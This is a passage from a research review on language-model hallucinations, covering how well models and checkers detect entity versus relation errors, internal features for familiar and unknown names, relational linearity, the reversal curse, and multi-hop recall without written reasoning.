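All fourteen models show the same order in all four languages and on both tasks. On English questions, they score 9 to 12 points lower on relation errors than on entity errors. Stronger models make fewer mistakes overall, but this gap hardly shrinks, so the ratio between the two mislabeling rates grows. Mistral-7B mislabels relation errors 1.5 times as often as entity errors, and GPT-4o more than three times as often.

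However, the model is given the original text next to the altered one and only has to name the type of change, not work out whether there is one. The test therefore doesn't measure whether a model would detect an error. A reader who wants to know whether an answer is true has no correct version to compare it with.

Some mistakes may therefore be disagreements about labels. For example, Abdaljalil and colleagues count a changed date as a relation error, so a model that calls it an entity error, as Mishra and colleagues would, is marked wrong. A model that tends to answer "entity" when unsure would also do well on entity errors and badly on other types.

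Abdaljalil and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o may recognise the errors more easily because it also wrote them. This can't explain why the other models show the same order. But all the models judged errors written on request, which may differ from the ones models make by accident. Relation errors were also harder to create. In Hindi and Turkish, the edits often produced ungrammatical sentences, which the researchers removed.

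### Errors that models made by themselves

Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, compare how researchers build tests of hallucination detectors. They warn that results on artificial errors may not carry over to natural ones, and that the error types in different tests match only loosely. AggreFact and FAVA both compare detectors by error type on natural errors, which Belikova and Rykov don't do.

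In AggreFact, a checking program receives an article and a summary and classifies the summary as accurate or inaccurate. The table shows how many faulty summaries five of the nine programs caught, as averages weighted by the number of summaries.

| Checker | CNN/DM: noun phrase errors | predicate errors | XSum: noun phrase errors | predicate errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuestEval | 68% | 62% | 38% | 48% |
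| SummaC-Conv | 70% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| QAFactEval | 69% | 60% | 59% | 72% |
| ChatGPT, answering yes or no | 60% | 50% | 77% | 84% |
| ChatGPT, reasoning first | 58% | 55% | 79% | 90% |

On CNN/DM, eight of the nine programs caught noun phrase errors more often than predicate errors, consistent with the results of Abdaljalil and colleagues. On XSum, all eight programs with results caught predicate errors more often, though two did so by less than three points. Seven of those eight were also better at catching whole sentences of added information than added noun phrases or predicates, whereas sentence-level errors were the hardest type for the models that Abdaljalil and colleagues tested.

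Even on CNN/DM, whether the programs caught noun phrase errors or predicate errors more often depended on the kind of mistake. When the summary added information that wasn't in the article, all nine programs caught noun phrase errors more often. When it misrepresented something in the article, five of the nine caught predicate errors more often, though only 60 summaries had a predicate error of this kind. About 90% of all these summaries come from models that were already dated in 2022, so the results may not hold for the subtler errors of newer models.

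Part of the reversal on XSum may come from how Tang and colleagues classified errors. For two of the four sets, including a large one from XSum, a program classed an error as a predicate error if the marked text contained a predicate, and otherwise as a noun phrase error. Longer errors are more likely to contain a predicate and may also be easier to catch.

Annotators often disagree about how much text to mark. Belikova and Rykov examined 154 English model outputs that several people had annotated. In 22.3% of the differing pairs of annotations, one person's marked text contained the other's. If one annotator marks "Ramos Mejia" and another marks "was born in Ramos Mejia", the first would count as a noun phrase error and the second as a predicate error under Tang and colleagues' rule. Obeso and colleagues had a related problem labelling data for their entity detector. When no single entity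 was wrong, their labelling program sometimes marked a whole phrase or clause.

Mishra and colleagues tested four checkers on the chatbot answers that the students had annotated. The errors in those answers came from ChatGPT and Llama 2, although Belikova and Rykov list the test as synthetic. Mishra and colleagues used artificial errors only to train FAVA, their own checker. The table shows the checkers' F1 scores.

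| Checker | ChatGPT's answers: entity | relation | Llama2-Chat-70B's answers: entity | relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 19.5% | 28.6% | 24.7% | 15.6% |
| ChatGPT with retrieved documents | 28.1% | 19.2% | 33.7% | 24.2% |
| GPT-4 | 38.6% | 16.6% | 55.5% | 60.0% |
| FAVA | 54.5% | 25.0% | 57.3% | 34.5% |

Entity errors have the higher score in six of the eight comparisons. The exceptions are ChatGPT checking its own answers and GPT-4 checking Llama's.

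Relation errors are rare, so even a few false alarms lower precision on them. False alarms don't affect recall, yet FAVA still caught a larger share of entity errors (55%) than of relation errors (33% in ChatGPT's answers and 38% in Llama's). A lack of training examples can't easily explain this gap, since entity and relation errors each made up about a fifth of the errors in FAVA's training data. But there were few relation errors to find, so catching one or two more could noticeably change the recall.

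Human readers also miss some types of error more often than others. In FRANK, three people judged each sentence. When two marked a coreference error and the third disagreed, the third saw no error at all in 69.7% of cases, more than for any other type. Pagnoni and colleagues suggest that someone who has just read the article fills in who "they" are without noticing that the summary doesn't identify them. A pronoun like this can attribute a statement to the wrong people, making a relational claim false even though every name in the summary is right.

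## Can a model recognise an entity and still invent facts about it?

Yes. Language models have internal signals for whether a name is familiar, and a familiar name can lead a model to answer even when it lacks the fact asked for. The model can then falsely link two real things, as when ChatGPT gave the wrong birthplace in a biography.

### From a familiar name to a false answer

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how this happens in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. They built a simplified copy of the model from parts called features, many of which correspond to a recognisable idea, such as an unfamiliar name. They then worked out which features strengthen or weaken one another.

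One question asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, a name the model doesn't know. Haiku declined to answer. But when it had to continue the sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" outside the chat format, it wrote "Pickleball". Lindsey and colleagues explain that training on ordinary text rewards plausible guesses, and that later training as an assistant teaches the model to decline instead. Their account of the chat version has four steps:

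1. Any question in the chat format activates "can't answer" features, so the model tends to decline by default.
2. A name activates "unknown name" features, which strengthen the "can't answer" features.
3. A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, also activates "known entity" and "known answer" features. These suppress the features that favour declining, and the model answers "Basketball".
4. A familiar name can have this effect even if the model lacks the fact in question.

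The evidence for the last step comes from asking Haiku to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. Haiku chose "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in Karpathy's field that he didn't write. Some of the "known" features were active, though more weakly than for Michael Jordan. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. It also declined, without any intervention, to name a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher.

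### What happens when researchers change the signals

Lindsey and colleagues also strengthened the "known" features in the question about Michael Batkin, and Haiku named an apparently random sport. When they suppressed those features in the question about Michael Jordan, it sometimes gave answers such as "Hypothetical". However, activating the "unknown name" features wasn't enough to make the model decline to answer about Jordan, and most interventions had to push features far beyond their original values. The method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and they present the successful cases. Their work shows that the mechanism can operate, but not how often it causes false answers.

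Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues had earlier found similar signals in Google's Gemma 2 models, using many more names (*Do I Know This Entity?*, 2024). They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called an entity "known" if the model got at least two facts right and "unknown" if it got them all wrong, and left out the rest. They then looked for features that were active on one group of names but not the other. The best features did this for all four kinds of entity. For example, "Michael Jordan" activates the known-entity feature, while the misspelling "Michael Joordan" activates the unknown-entity feature.

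A model represents each token as a long list of numbers, or vector. To strengthen a feature, Ferrando and colleagues added a multiple of the feature's own vector d to the model's vector x at the end of the name and at the tokens that close the question:

x_new = x + αd.

Steering Gemma 2 2B with the unknown-entity feature made it decline almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities. Steering with the known-entity feature reduced refusals only slightly, although the model did invent an answer about a basketball player who doesn't exist. Removing the unknown-entity feature's direction from the model's weights reduced refusals much more. The effects were weaker in two larger models.

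The signal may also affect recall itself. Some parts of the model, called attention heads, copy facts from the name to the place where the answer begins. Ferrando and colleagues found that these heads attended less to unknown names, and that strengthening the unknown-entity feature reduced their attention to known names too.

But these experiments made very large changes, adding a vector about twice as long as the model's own. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, repeated the experiment and raised refusals from 33% to 79% on 400 questions about unknown entities. When they instead set the unknown-entity feature to a high value within its natural range, refusals rose by only 1.5 points, which could be chance.

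They also swapped feature values between matched questions about known and unknown entities. Gemma declined 28 percentage points more often when the entity was unknown. Copying the unknown-entity feature's value into the question about a known entity reproduced 12% of this difference, and copying the known-entity feature's value reproduced 5%. Neither effect was distinguishable from zero. The two features can control refusals when researchers change them strongly enough, but they seem to play only a small part in the model's usual decisions.

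Familiarity could still matter through a broader signal. Che and Li calculated the average difference between a model's vectors for known and unknown names. They then copied each unknown name's value along this difference to a known name. In Llama 3.1 8B, this reproduced 89% of the difference in refusals between known and unknown names. Copying values from known names to unknown ones removed only 7% of it, perhaps because other parts of the model carry the same information. In Gemma, the first change reproduced 27% of the difference and the reverse removed 61%.

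Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, also found that recognising an unknown name and declining to answer are partly separate. A simple classifier applied to Gemma 2 2B's internal activity perfectly separated questions about real entities from questions about invented ones, such as what the capital of "Norlandia" is. The model still invented answers to about 70% of the questions about invented entities. Adding the average difference in activity between the two groups of questions to the model's internal state made it decline less often, not more.

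A direction chosen partly for its link to refusal worked better. It raised refusals from 13% to 60% on questions about plausible but invented facts, such as who signed the "Treaty of Valmora", while the model wrongly declined only one of 55 questions about real things. The model evidently had information that could have prevented many of its made-up answers but didn't use it.

### How often a familiar name comes with false facts

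*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) compared recognition and factual accuracy in four Polish models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. The test included 42 famous athletes, 42 obscure ones and 42 invented names. Each model had to say in one sentence who the person was, five times per name.

| Model size (parameters) | How well internal activity separates famous from invented names | Famous athletes with five correct answers out of five |
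|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.99 | 6 of 42 |
| 4.5 billion | 1.00 | 16 of 42 |
| 7 billion | 0.99 | 24 of 42 |
| 11 billion | 1.00 | 33 of 42 |

The middle column shows the chance that a trained classifier ranks a random pair of names in the right order, so guessing gives 0.5. The classifier can distinguish the names almost perfectly even from the smallest model's activity, but that model gives consistently correct answers about only six athletes. Small models mostly failed by identifying the person correctly and then adding invented achievements, such as a world championship that the footballer Robert Lewandowski never won, so a correct identification and a false link can appear in the same sentence.

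This comparison isn't quite fair, because telling famous names from invented ones is much easier than writing a correct sentence. Brzezinka also tested whether the same kind of classifier could tell which famous athletes a model would get wrong. Where there were enough right and wrong cases, its scores ranged from 0.58 to 0.93, and some were within the range expected by chance. Internal activity is therefore a far more reliable guide to whether a name is familiar than to whether an answer about it will be right. Ferrando and colleagues found something similar in a small Gemma model, where their best feature for separating right from wrong answers scored 0.73 on the same scale.

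The Polish models also show that not every chat model declines by default. Only two of their 2,520 answers were refusals, though most were about obscure or invented athletes. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026), which tests whether models recognise people's names, similarly found that some models declined to describe little-known people, while others always wrote a confident biography.

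More recent models make fewer such errors. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5.5 recognised 92.7% of the public figures it was asked about. For those it recognised, its answers matched the open database Wikidata 97.1% of the time on age and 87.2% on country of residence. The conditional relation error rate for residence is therefore about 13%, compared with an error rate of about 3% for age, which is an attribute. Some of the difference may come from people who have moved, and one attribute and one relation are too few to generalise from.

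Current models also still make recognition errors. Sonnet 5.5 claimed to recognise 5.1% of fully invented names, and Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna claimed to recognise 14% to 20%.

The risk also depends on the kind of fact. *FactNet* (2026), a large collection of facts with supporting evidence, tested GPT-4o on a sample of them. In English, the model was wrong on 12.8% of geographic facts, 16.5% of quantities, 31.7% of facts classed as relational and 34.2% of facts about time. It declined to answer fewer than 3% of the questions. But many geographic facts, such as which country a town is in, also link two things, so relational claims vary widely in difficulty. The test also didn't establish which entities GPT-4o recognised.

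### Linear relations

One possible reason for such differences is that models store some relations in a more regular way than others. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, call a relation linear if a single map roughly carries the vector of each subject to the vector of its object:

o ≈ Ws + b.

For the relation between landmarks and their countries, s is the vector of a landmark and o is the vector of its country. The matrix W and the vector b are the same for every landmark. If a relation isn't linear, no single choice of W and b works well for all subjects.

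Lu and colleagues suggest that a linear relation gives a model an easy way to produce an answer, even when the subject doesn't exist. The linear map turns almost any landmark-like vector into something that resembles a country. Without such a map, the model depends more on what it has learned about the subject, and it may be more likely to decline to answer if it has learned nothing.

To measure linearity, the researchers fitted W and b on three quarters of a set of real triples and tested the map on the rest. Their score is

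Δcos = average of [cos(Ws + b, o) − cos(s, o)].

The cosine between two vectors is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The score therefore measures how much closer the map's output is to the right answer than the subject's own vector is.

If the vectors of all countries point in similar directions, a map that always returned an average country would score well without finding the right one. Lu and colleagues therefore also checked whether the map led to the same first token as the full model, on questions the model answered correctly. Across 28 relations, it did so 53% to 56% of the time, compared with about 20% for always choosing the most common token. This suggests that the maps carry some information about the particular subject as well as about the type of answer.

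### Invented landmarks and invented companies

Lu and colleagues' SyntHal test covers 15 relations, with 200 invented subjects for each. A search of Wikipedia and Wikidata found possible matches for only five of the 3,000 questions, all about superheroes. The right response is always to decline, so any specific answer counts as an invention.

The question "What country is Tedoso Hall in?" belongs to a relation with a linearity score of 0.94, and one model answered "United States". "Who is the CEO of Dalete Systems?" belongs to a relation with a score of 0.62, and one model answered "Golan Vekstein". Low linearity evidently doesn't rule out invention. But the model had to make up a person to answer the second question, while the first only required picking a likely country.

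Across the 15 relations, models invented answers more often for those with higher linearity. The table shows the correlation for each model, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 is none. It also shows how often each model invented an answer under different instructions.

| Model | Correlation with linearity | Inventions when told to answer in a short phrase | Inventions with no instruction | Inventions when told to admit not knowing |
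|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 0.66 | 63.5% | 37.8% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.58 | 20.5% | 0.1% | 0.03% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.84 | 48.0% | 26.7% | 3.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.60 | 87.1% | 27.2% | 0% |

The correlations were measured with the short-phrase instruction, which probably encourages guessing. Without it, they remained between 0.66 and 0.80 for three of the models, while Llama invented too few answers to show a pattern. Two larger Mistral models, with 24 and 123 billion parameters, had correlations of 0.90 and 0.58.

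Telling the models to say when they don't know an answer almost stopped them from inventing facts, so they can usually decline questions about unknown subjects. However, Lu and colleagues tried this instruction only on made-up subjects. It might also make the models decline questions about real subjects that they would otherwise answer correctly.

The correlations are uncertain because they are based on only fifteen relations. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the relations, the 95% interval for Gemma's correlation ran from 0.19 to 0.95. The correlation stayed positive in every model no matter which single relation they left out.

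The number of possible answers, rather than linearity, could explain the difference. A model could guess a landmark's country more easily than a company's chief executive, because a few countries have many of the world's famous landmarks while almost every company has a different chief executive. To test this, Lu and colleagues calculated the effective number of answers, e^H, where H is the entropy of the answers in the real triples. Four equally common answers count as four, but if one of them is nearly always right, they count as little more than one. After they controlled for the logarithm of this number, linearity no longer had a statistically significant effect (p = 0.09). The effect remained significant with five other controls for the range of answers, but these results don't clearly separate linearity from ease of guessing.

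### Real subjects

Across 28 relations with real subjects, however, all four models answered more accurately when linearity was higher, not counting questions they declined. Lu and colleagues speculate that models may need fewer examples to learn a linear relation. The same regularity could then help a model recall facts it has learned, but also make it easier for the model to invent an answer when it hasn't learned the fact.

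Which effect matters more depends on how often people ask about unknown subjects. Suppose a model is wrong about 20% of known subjects for a linear relation and 50% for a non-linear one, but invents answers for 90% and 30% of unknown subjects, respectively. If u is the share of questions about unknown subjects, the overall error rates are

- 0.2(1 − u) + 0.9u for the linear relation;
- 0.5(1 − u) + 0.3u for the non-linear relation.

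These are equal when u is one third. The model makes fewer errors on the linear relation if less than a third of the questions are about unknown subjects, and fewer on the non-linear relation if more than a third are.

When models answered wrongly about more linear relations, a larger share of their answers tended to be real things of the right type (correlations of 0.75 to 0.82). For example, one model named Nike as the developer of the iISO flash shoe, a camera part. On the less linear relation between people and their fathers, a model named "Salomon Menuhin" as the father of the violinist Yehudi Menuhin, although no publicly known person has that name. Errors on linear relations may be harder to catch, because a reader who looks up "Nike" will find a real company. Some answers counted as wrong may be right, because the researchers compared each with a single recorded answer, and a person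 can have two occupations, for example.

Results from the Polish models and Claude Sonnet 5.5 support the idea that a model can recognise an entity without knowing facts about it. The Karpathy example gives a plausible mechanism for some of the resulting errors. SyntHal adds little direct support because all its subjects are unfamiliar, and its result is only a correlation across relations. Lu and colleagues didn't change how linear a relation was inside a model or test whether the fitted maps produce the answers that models invent.

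A more direct test would use entities that a model recognises and facts that it lacks, and compare how often the model invents an answer for different relations. *KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) has part of this design. It requires a model to write a short description of an entity that includes three particular facts, and it checks the facts only if the description fits the right entity. But it counts a missing fact as an error, so it would have to score omissions and inventions separately.

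## Do errors grow when facts must be reversed or chained?

Errors grow when a model has to answer immediately from memory. It can learn a fact in one direction and fail to recall it in the other, or know two facts and fail to combine them. Models can usually reverse a fact that is in the prompt, and they can usually chain facts when they write out their steps. The newest models can combine more facts without written steps than 2024 models could.

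### Facts that work in one direction

Anyone who learns that Daphne Barrington directed *A Journey Through Time* can also answer the question "Who directed *A Journey Through Time*?" In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested whether language models can do the same. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on facts about invented celebrities, 30 with the name first and 30 with the description first. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings, always in the same order. Other facts appeared in both orders, in separate documents, to help the model learn that facts can be reversed.

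| Order in training | Accuracy when asked in that order | Accuracy when asked in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

Given a description from the name-first set, the model assigned the right name no higher probability than a random one. So it hadn't partly learned the answer and merely failed to output it. Smaller models and a much larger training set gave the same result.

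Berglund and colleagues also tested real facts. GPT-4 correctly named a parent of a famous person 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When given the parent from each of these pairs, it named the child only 33% of the time, even though one correct answer in ten attempts was enough. For example, it identified Tom Cruise's mother as Mary Lee Pfeiffer but couldn't name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son.

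This test isolates the effect of reversal less well than the one with invented celebrities, because the parent's name is usually much less familiar than the child's, and an unfamiliar name can itself make a model decline to answer. GPT-4's training may also have discouraged it from revealing personal information, but Llama-1 models without such training also did much better at naming parents than children. Neither test separates false answers from refusals, so the scores measure how often recall fails, not how often models make false claims.

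GPT-4 can easily reverse a fact that is stated in its prompt. The failure to reverse facts therefore concerns those a model learned during training.

Swapping the names in a true relational claim can make it false. If Ann admires Bob, then Bob is admired by Ann, but Bob may not admire Ann. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) therefore writes a fact as A R B and its reverse as B R⁻¹ A, where R⁻¹ is the inverse of R. A model that swapped names regardless of the relation would do well on some reversal tests but make more false claims.

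### Why direction matters

Standard language models learn to predict each word from the words before it, so a sentence with the name first trains them to produce the description from the name. *DiffER* (2026) summarises a common explanation that the layers that store facts work like a one-way dictionary, going from an entry to its value but not back. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves that, in a simplified model, training only on forward facts gives the right reverse answer no advantage over wrong ones.

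Other training methods reduce reversal errors. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), GLM, a model with a different training objective, scored about 80% on a reversed task where Llama scored 0%. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, which greatly improved performance on reversed questions. They argue that adding a larger amount of ordinary text won't solve the problem, because word frequencies are so uneven that many facts will always be rare.

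Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, suggest a deeper cause, which is that models fail to connect different internal representations of the same thing. They trained small models on invented facts, stated in both directions for some entities and in only one for others. When each entity had its own vector instead of a name, the models learned to reverse facts, with a mean reciprocal rank between 0.81 and 0.98. A score of 1 means the right answer always ranked first, and 0.5 is the score if it always ranked second. When the same entities had two-word names, accuracy was 0.0%.

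Wang and Sun propose two reasons for the difference. A model may represent a person differently when it reads the name than when it is about to write it, so what it learns in one role doesn't carry over to the other. Similar names also interfere with each other during training. Let a and b be the vectors for two people, and α and β the activity that their names cause in the layer below. Ignoring some details, one training step changes a by

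Δa = −η‖α‖² ∂L/∂a − η(αᵀβ) ∂L/∂b,

where L is the error that training reduces and η is the step size. The last term is the interference. It is zero if the names activate separate parts of the layer, and it grows as they overlap, even if the people have nothing in common.

Their experiments support both ideas. A model that predicted entities instead of the words in their names could reverse facts, but it got worse as more entities shared a name. Adding a memory layer that stored names more separately improved the results further. The memory layer alone didn't help a standard model, which suggests that inconsistent representations are the main obstacle. But the design worked only because the researchers knew where each name ended and each name belonged to exactly one entity, so it isn't yet a general remedy.

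A model that passes a reversal test may have stored the fact separately in each direction. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, studied training methods in which a model predicts words from later words as well as earlier ones. The models learned to reverse a fact only when training explicitly required them to predict its first entity. Their internal representations suggest that they stored the two directions as separate entries, so these methods may work by teaching each fact twice, once in each direction.

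The GPT-4 scores date from 2023, so they can't show how often the leading models of late 2026 fail on reversed questions. The newer studies suggest that standard training alone still doesn't make a fact reversible. A model can answer correctly if its training data gives the fact in both directions, or if it looks the fact up, which puts it in the prompt.

### What score to expect on chained questions

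A chained question requires two or more facts. "In what year was the director of *Jaws* born?" has two steps, or hops, from the film to its director and then from the director to a birth year. The birth year is an attribute, but a model can only reach it through a relation.

A wrong answer to a chained question doesn't show whether the model lacked a fact or failed to combine the facts it had. Suppose a model knows the fact needed for each step 90% of the time, independently. It would know both facts in a two-step chain 81% of the time, so only a shortfall below 81% would be a failure to combine them. Even if the model combined facts perfectly, its expected score would fall to 73% for three steps and 66% for four.

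Independence matters little in this example, since the model knows both steps for 80% to 90% of questions either way. It could still answer some of the other questions correctly by guessing or by having memorised the final answer.

The compositionality gap, which Press and colleagues introduced in 2022, measures the failure to combine directly. It is the share of chained questions that a model gets wrong among those where it gets every single step right:

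gap = 1 − P(chained answer right | all steps right).

If the model above answers 50% of chained questions correctly, and knows both steps for each of them, its gap is 1 − 50/81, or 38%. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) describes the gap as a share of all questions, which would give 31% for the same answers. The paper reports that Press and colleagues found a gap in the GPT-3 models, and also finds one in newer models.

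Shortcuts can hide a model's difficulty with chaining facts. A model may correctly answer which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born just because her name often appears near "United States" in its training data. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues) therefore excludes questions whose first entity and answer might have appeared together in training.

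### Combining two facts without written steps

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, used invented facts to avoid shortcuts. They fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o, on these facts, for example that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. They then asked the models where Russ's spouse was born. Training included the combined question and answer for 450 chains, but only the single facts for another 243.

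On those 243 chains, the models recalled the single facts almost perfectly and did well on the combined questions when they wrote out the steps. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance. Llama 3 8B could combine facts without written steps if both were in the same training document or in the prompt.

The model could also sometimes combine an invented fact with one from its original training, such as naming the creator of an invented person's favourite programming language. It scored about 20% on this. It recalled over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, so it would have scored about 64% if it had combined them perfectly.

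In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, Shi (2026) studied a similar case, in which fine-tuning changes a known fact, such as a person's citizenship. Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters correctly combined 51% to 54% of the original chains. After ordinary fine-tuning on one changed fact, they combined only about 30%, even though they recalled at least 97% of the new facts and knew 86% to 91% of the second steps.

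In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) tested larger open models, including versions of DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron, on chains of real facts from Wikidata. They used a chain only if the model could recall every fact in it, so the compositionality gap is the share of wrong answers.

| Study | Source of the two facts | Both steps known | Chained answers right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
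| Balesni and colleagues | Both from fine-tuning, in separate documents | Nearly all | No better than chance | Almost total |
| Balesni and colleagues | One from fine-tuning, one from original training | About 64% | About 20% | About 69% |
| Shi | One from fine-tuning, one from original training | 83–91% | About 30% | About 65% |
| Detkov and colleagues | Both from original training | 100%, by selection | 37–64% | 36–63% |

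The gaps in the second and third rows are estimates that assume the two steps are independent. The models also differ between rows, but Shi's comparison shows the effect of fine-tuning within the same models. Tests with newly taught facts therefore make models look worse at combining facts from their original training than they are.

Balesni and colleagues suspect that the middle entity causes the problem. The model learns to produce "Hay" as an answer about Russ, but it must then look up another fact about Hay without writing the name. Shi's results support this. Replacing the internal representation of "that person's country" with the one the model forms when it reads "Japan" roughly doubled the accuracy of fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models. Training that brings the two representations closer together raised accuracy from about 30% to between 62% and 71%.

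In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on single facts and some chains. The model learned to answer new chains only if their second fact had appeared as the second step of another chain. This might explain the puzzle in Balesni and colleagues' results, because their invented second facts had never been the second step of a chain, while well-known facts about programming languages probably had been.

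Some of these errors are easier to spot than others. In 25% to 56% of the errors that Shi examined, the model answered with the middle entity, such as "Japan" when asked for a head of state, which a reader would notice immediately. A reader is less likely to notice if the model names the leader of the person's former country, because that leader is a real person in the right role.

### Longer chains and newer models

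Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, tested leading models in January 2026. One question asks which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death. Each type of question has many possible answers, so always choosing the most common one would score below 5%. Greenblatt followed some questions with the numbers 1 to 300, which contain no useful information but let the model do more processing before it answers.

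| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4, with added numbers | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, with added numbers | 60% | 34% |

No model did much better than chance on four hops. Greenblatt couldn't switch off Gemini's reasoning, so he discarded any answer that included it, and he estimates a just-under-10% chance that hidden reasoning still greatly inflated its scores. Opus 4's two-hop score rose from 31% to 52% when the facts were better known.

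Chaining facts seems to add difficulty beyond that of recalling several facts. Models did better when they had to recall several numbers separately and add them than when they had to use each fact to find the next.

GPT-6 Astra can follow longer chains. Subramani (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol in September 2026 and checked that neither model used reasoning tokens. Four of the questions involve an airport named after an inventor. They ask for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in the inventor's surname. They differ only in how they identify the city the airport serves.

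| How the question identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The capital farthest down the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The capital farthest down the longest river through Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Replacing "Ulm" with a description cut Astra's accuracy from 62% to 20%. Astra has almost certainly learned that Einstein was born in Ulm, so the drop reflects a failure to combine facts, not a missing fact. Subramani estimates Astra's limit at four to five hops and Sol's at two to three. These estimates are rough because they come from 24 hand-written prompts, and the prompts in the table were chosen to show the difference between the models.

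Astra's lead may come from a looped architecture, which passes a model's internal state through the same layers more than once. Subramani suggests that this gives the model another chance to look up a fact after finding the previous one, though OpenAI attributes the improvement to greater intelligence. Experiments on small models partly support the looping idea. Zhang and colleagues' model could combine the previously difficult facts once its upper and lower layers shared parameters. But in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (2026), a looped model still failed on such facts when training included two or four chained sentences per single fact. Other researchers had succeeded with about seven or more, so looping may help only if training contains enough chains.

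### Chaining facts from the prompt

Models combine facts much better when the prompt contains them. Detkov and colleagues put the Wikidata chains in the prompt with invented names, so that models couldn't rely on memory, and mixed in 16 irrelevant chains. Without writing out intermediate steps, DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron answered all the two-hop questions and at least 94% of the three-hop ones correctly. From memory, they scored at most 12% on chains of four or more hops.

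Models can fail to chain facts even when the facts are in the prompt. At six hops, Kimi's accuracy fell to 29% and the other two models did no better than chance. In networks of 50 to 60 points, the same three models could name a neighbour of a given point at least 99% of the time, but a point exactly two hops away only 9% to 40% of the time. Finding a point exactly two hops away is harder than following a single chain, because the model must also rule out points it could reach in one hop.

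Small models can fail even on very simple chains. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) tested models with up to 8 billion parameters and no training beyond predicting text. The prompt listed three people's birth years and said who else was born in the same year as each. When asked for the birth year of one of the other people, the best models were right about 50% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Most of that advantage disappeared when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of unrelated text.

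### How much written steps help

When a model knows the individual facts, writing out the steps prevents most of the errors it would otherwise make in chaining them. In Greenblatt's test, Claude Opus 4.5 answered 99.7% of the single steps correctly, so it would score about 99% on two- or three-hop questions if it combined them perfectly. Without written steps, it scored lower on two-hop questions than Opus 4, which got 31%. With reasoning, it scored over 95% at every chain length, which closed more than nine tenths of the gap to 99% on two-hop questions.

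*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) gives one theoretical reason why writing out the steps helps so much. The model can write the middle entity as a word, then read it back and do another ordinary lookup. With N entities and R relations, the vector size needed to answer a k-hop question directly grows roughly as R^k log N, unless the model has a very wide layer elsewhere. With written steps, it grows only as R log N + k. If there are ten relations, each extra hop multiplies the first expression by ten but adds only one to the second.

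Written steps can't supply facts that a model lacks. *Omanic* (2026) grouped chained questions by how many of their single steps a model got wrong. Even when the model got all the single steps right, it answered only about 60% of the chained questions correctly without writing out the steps. The benefit of writing them out shrank with each wrong step and disappeared at three (−0.7 points). Each written step is also a claim that can be false, and a false one can lead the model to look up the next fact about the wrong entity.

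## Do training data and training objectives explain the gap?

Training data and training objectives explain part of the gap. Captions mention relations less often than objects, and a common way of training image encoders seldom rewards them for distinguishing "the woman watches the dog" from "the dog watches the woman". But how often a relation appears in training data doesn't reliably predict how hard it is. Few experiments have changed the data and then measured errors about relations.

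### Most combinations are rare

With n kinds of object and r relations, there are r × n × n possible triples. For 1,000 kinds of object and 50 relations, that makes 50 million. Most are absurd, such as (cloud, rides, spoon), but even if only 1% make sense, that leaves 500 for every kind of object.

Wu, Ji and colleagues, who created R-Bench, counted about 765,000 relation words in 591,753 captions of MSCOCO photographs. Even if each word belonged to a different triple, the captions would cover only 1.5% of the 50 million triples. MSCOCO captions also contain 86% of the kinds of object in R-Bench's own questions and 93% of the relations, but only 44% of the triples.

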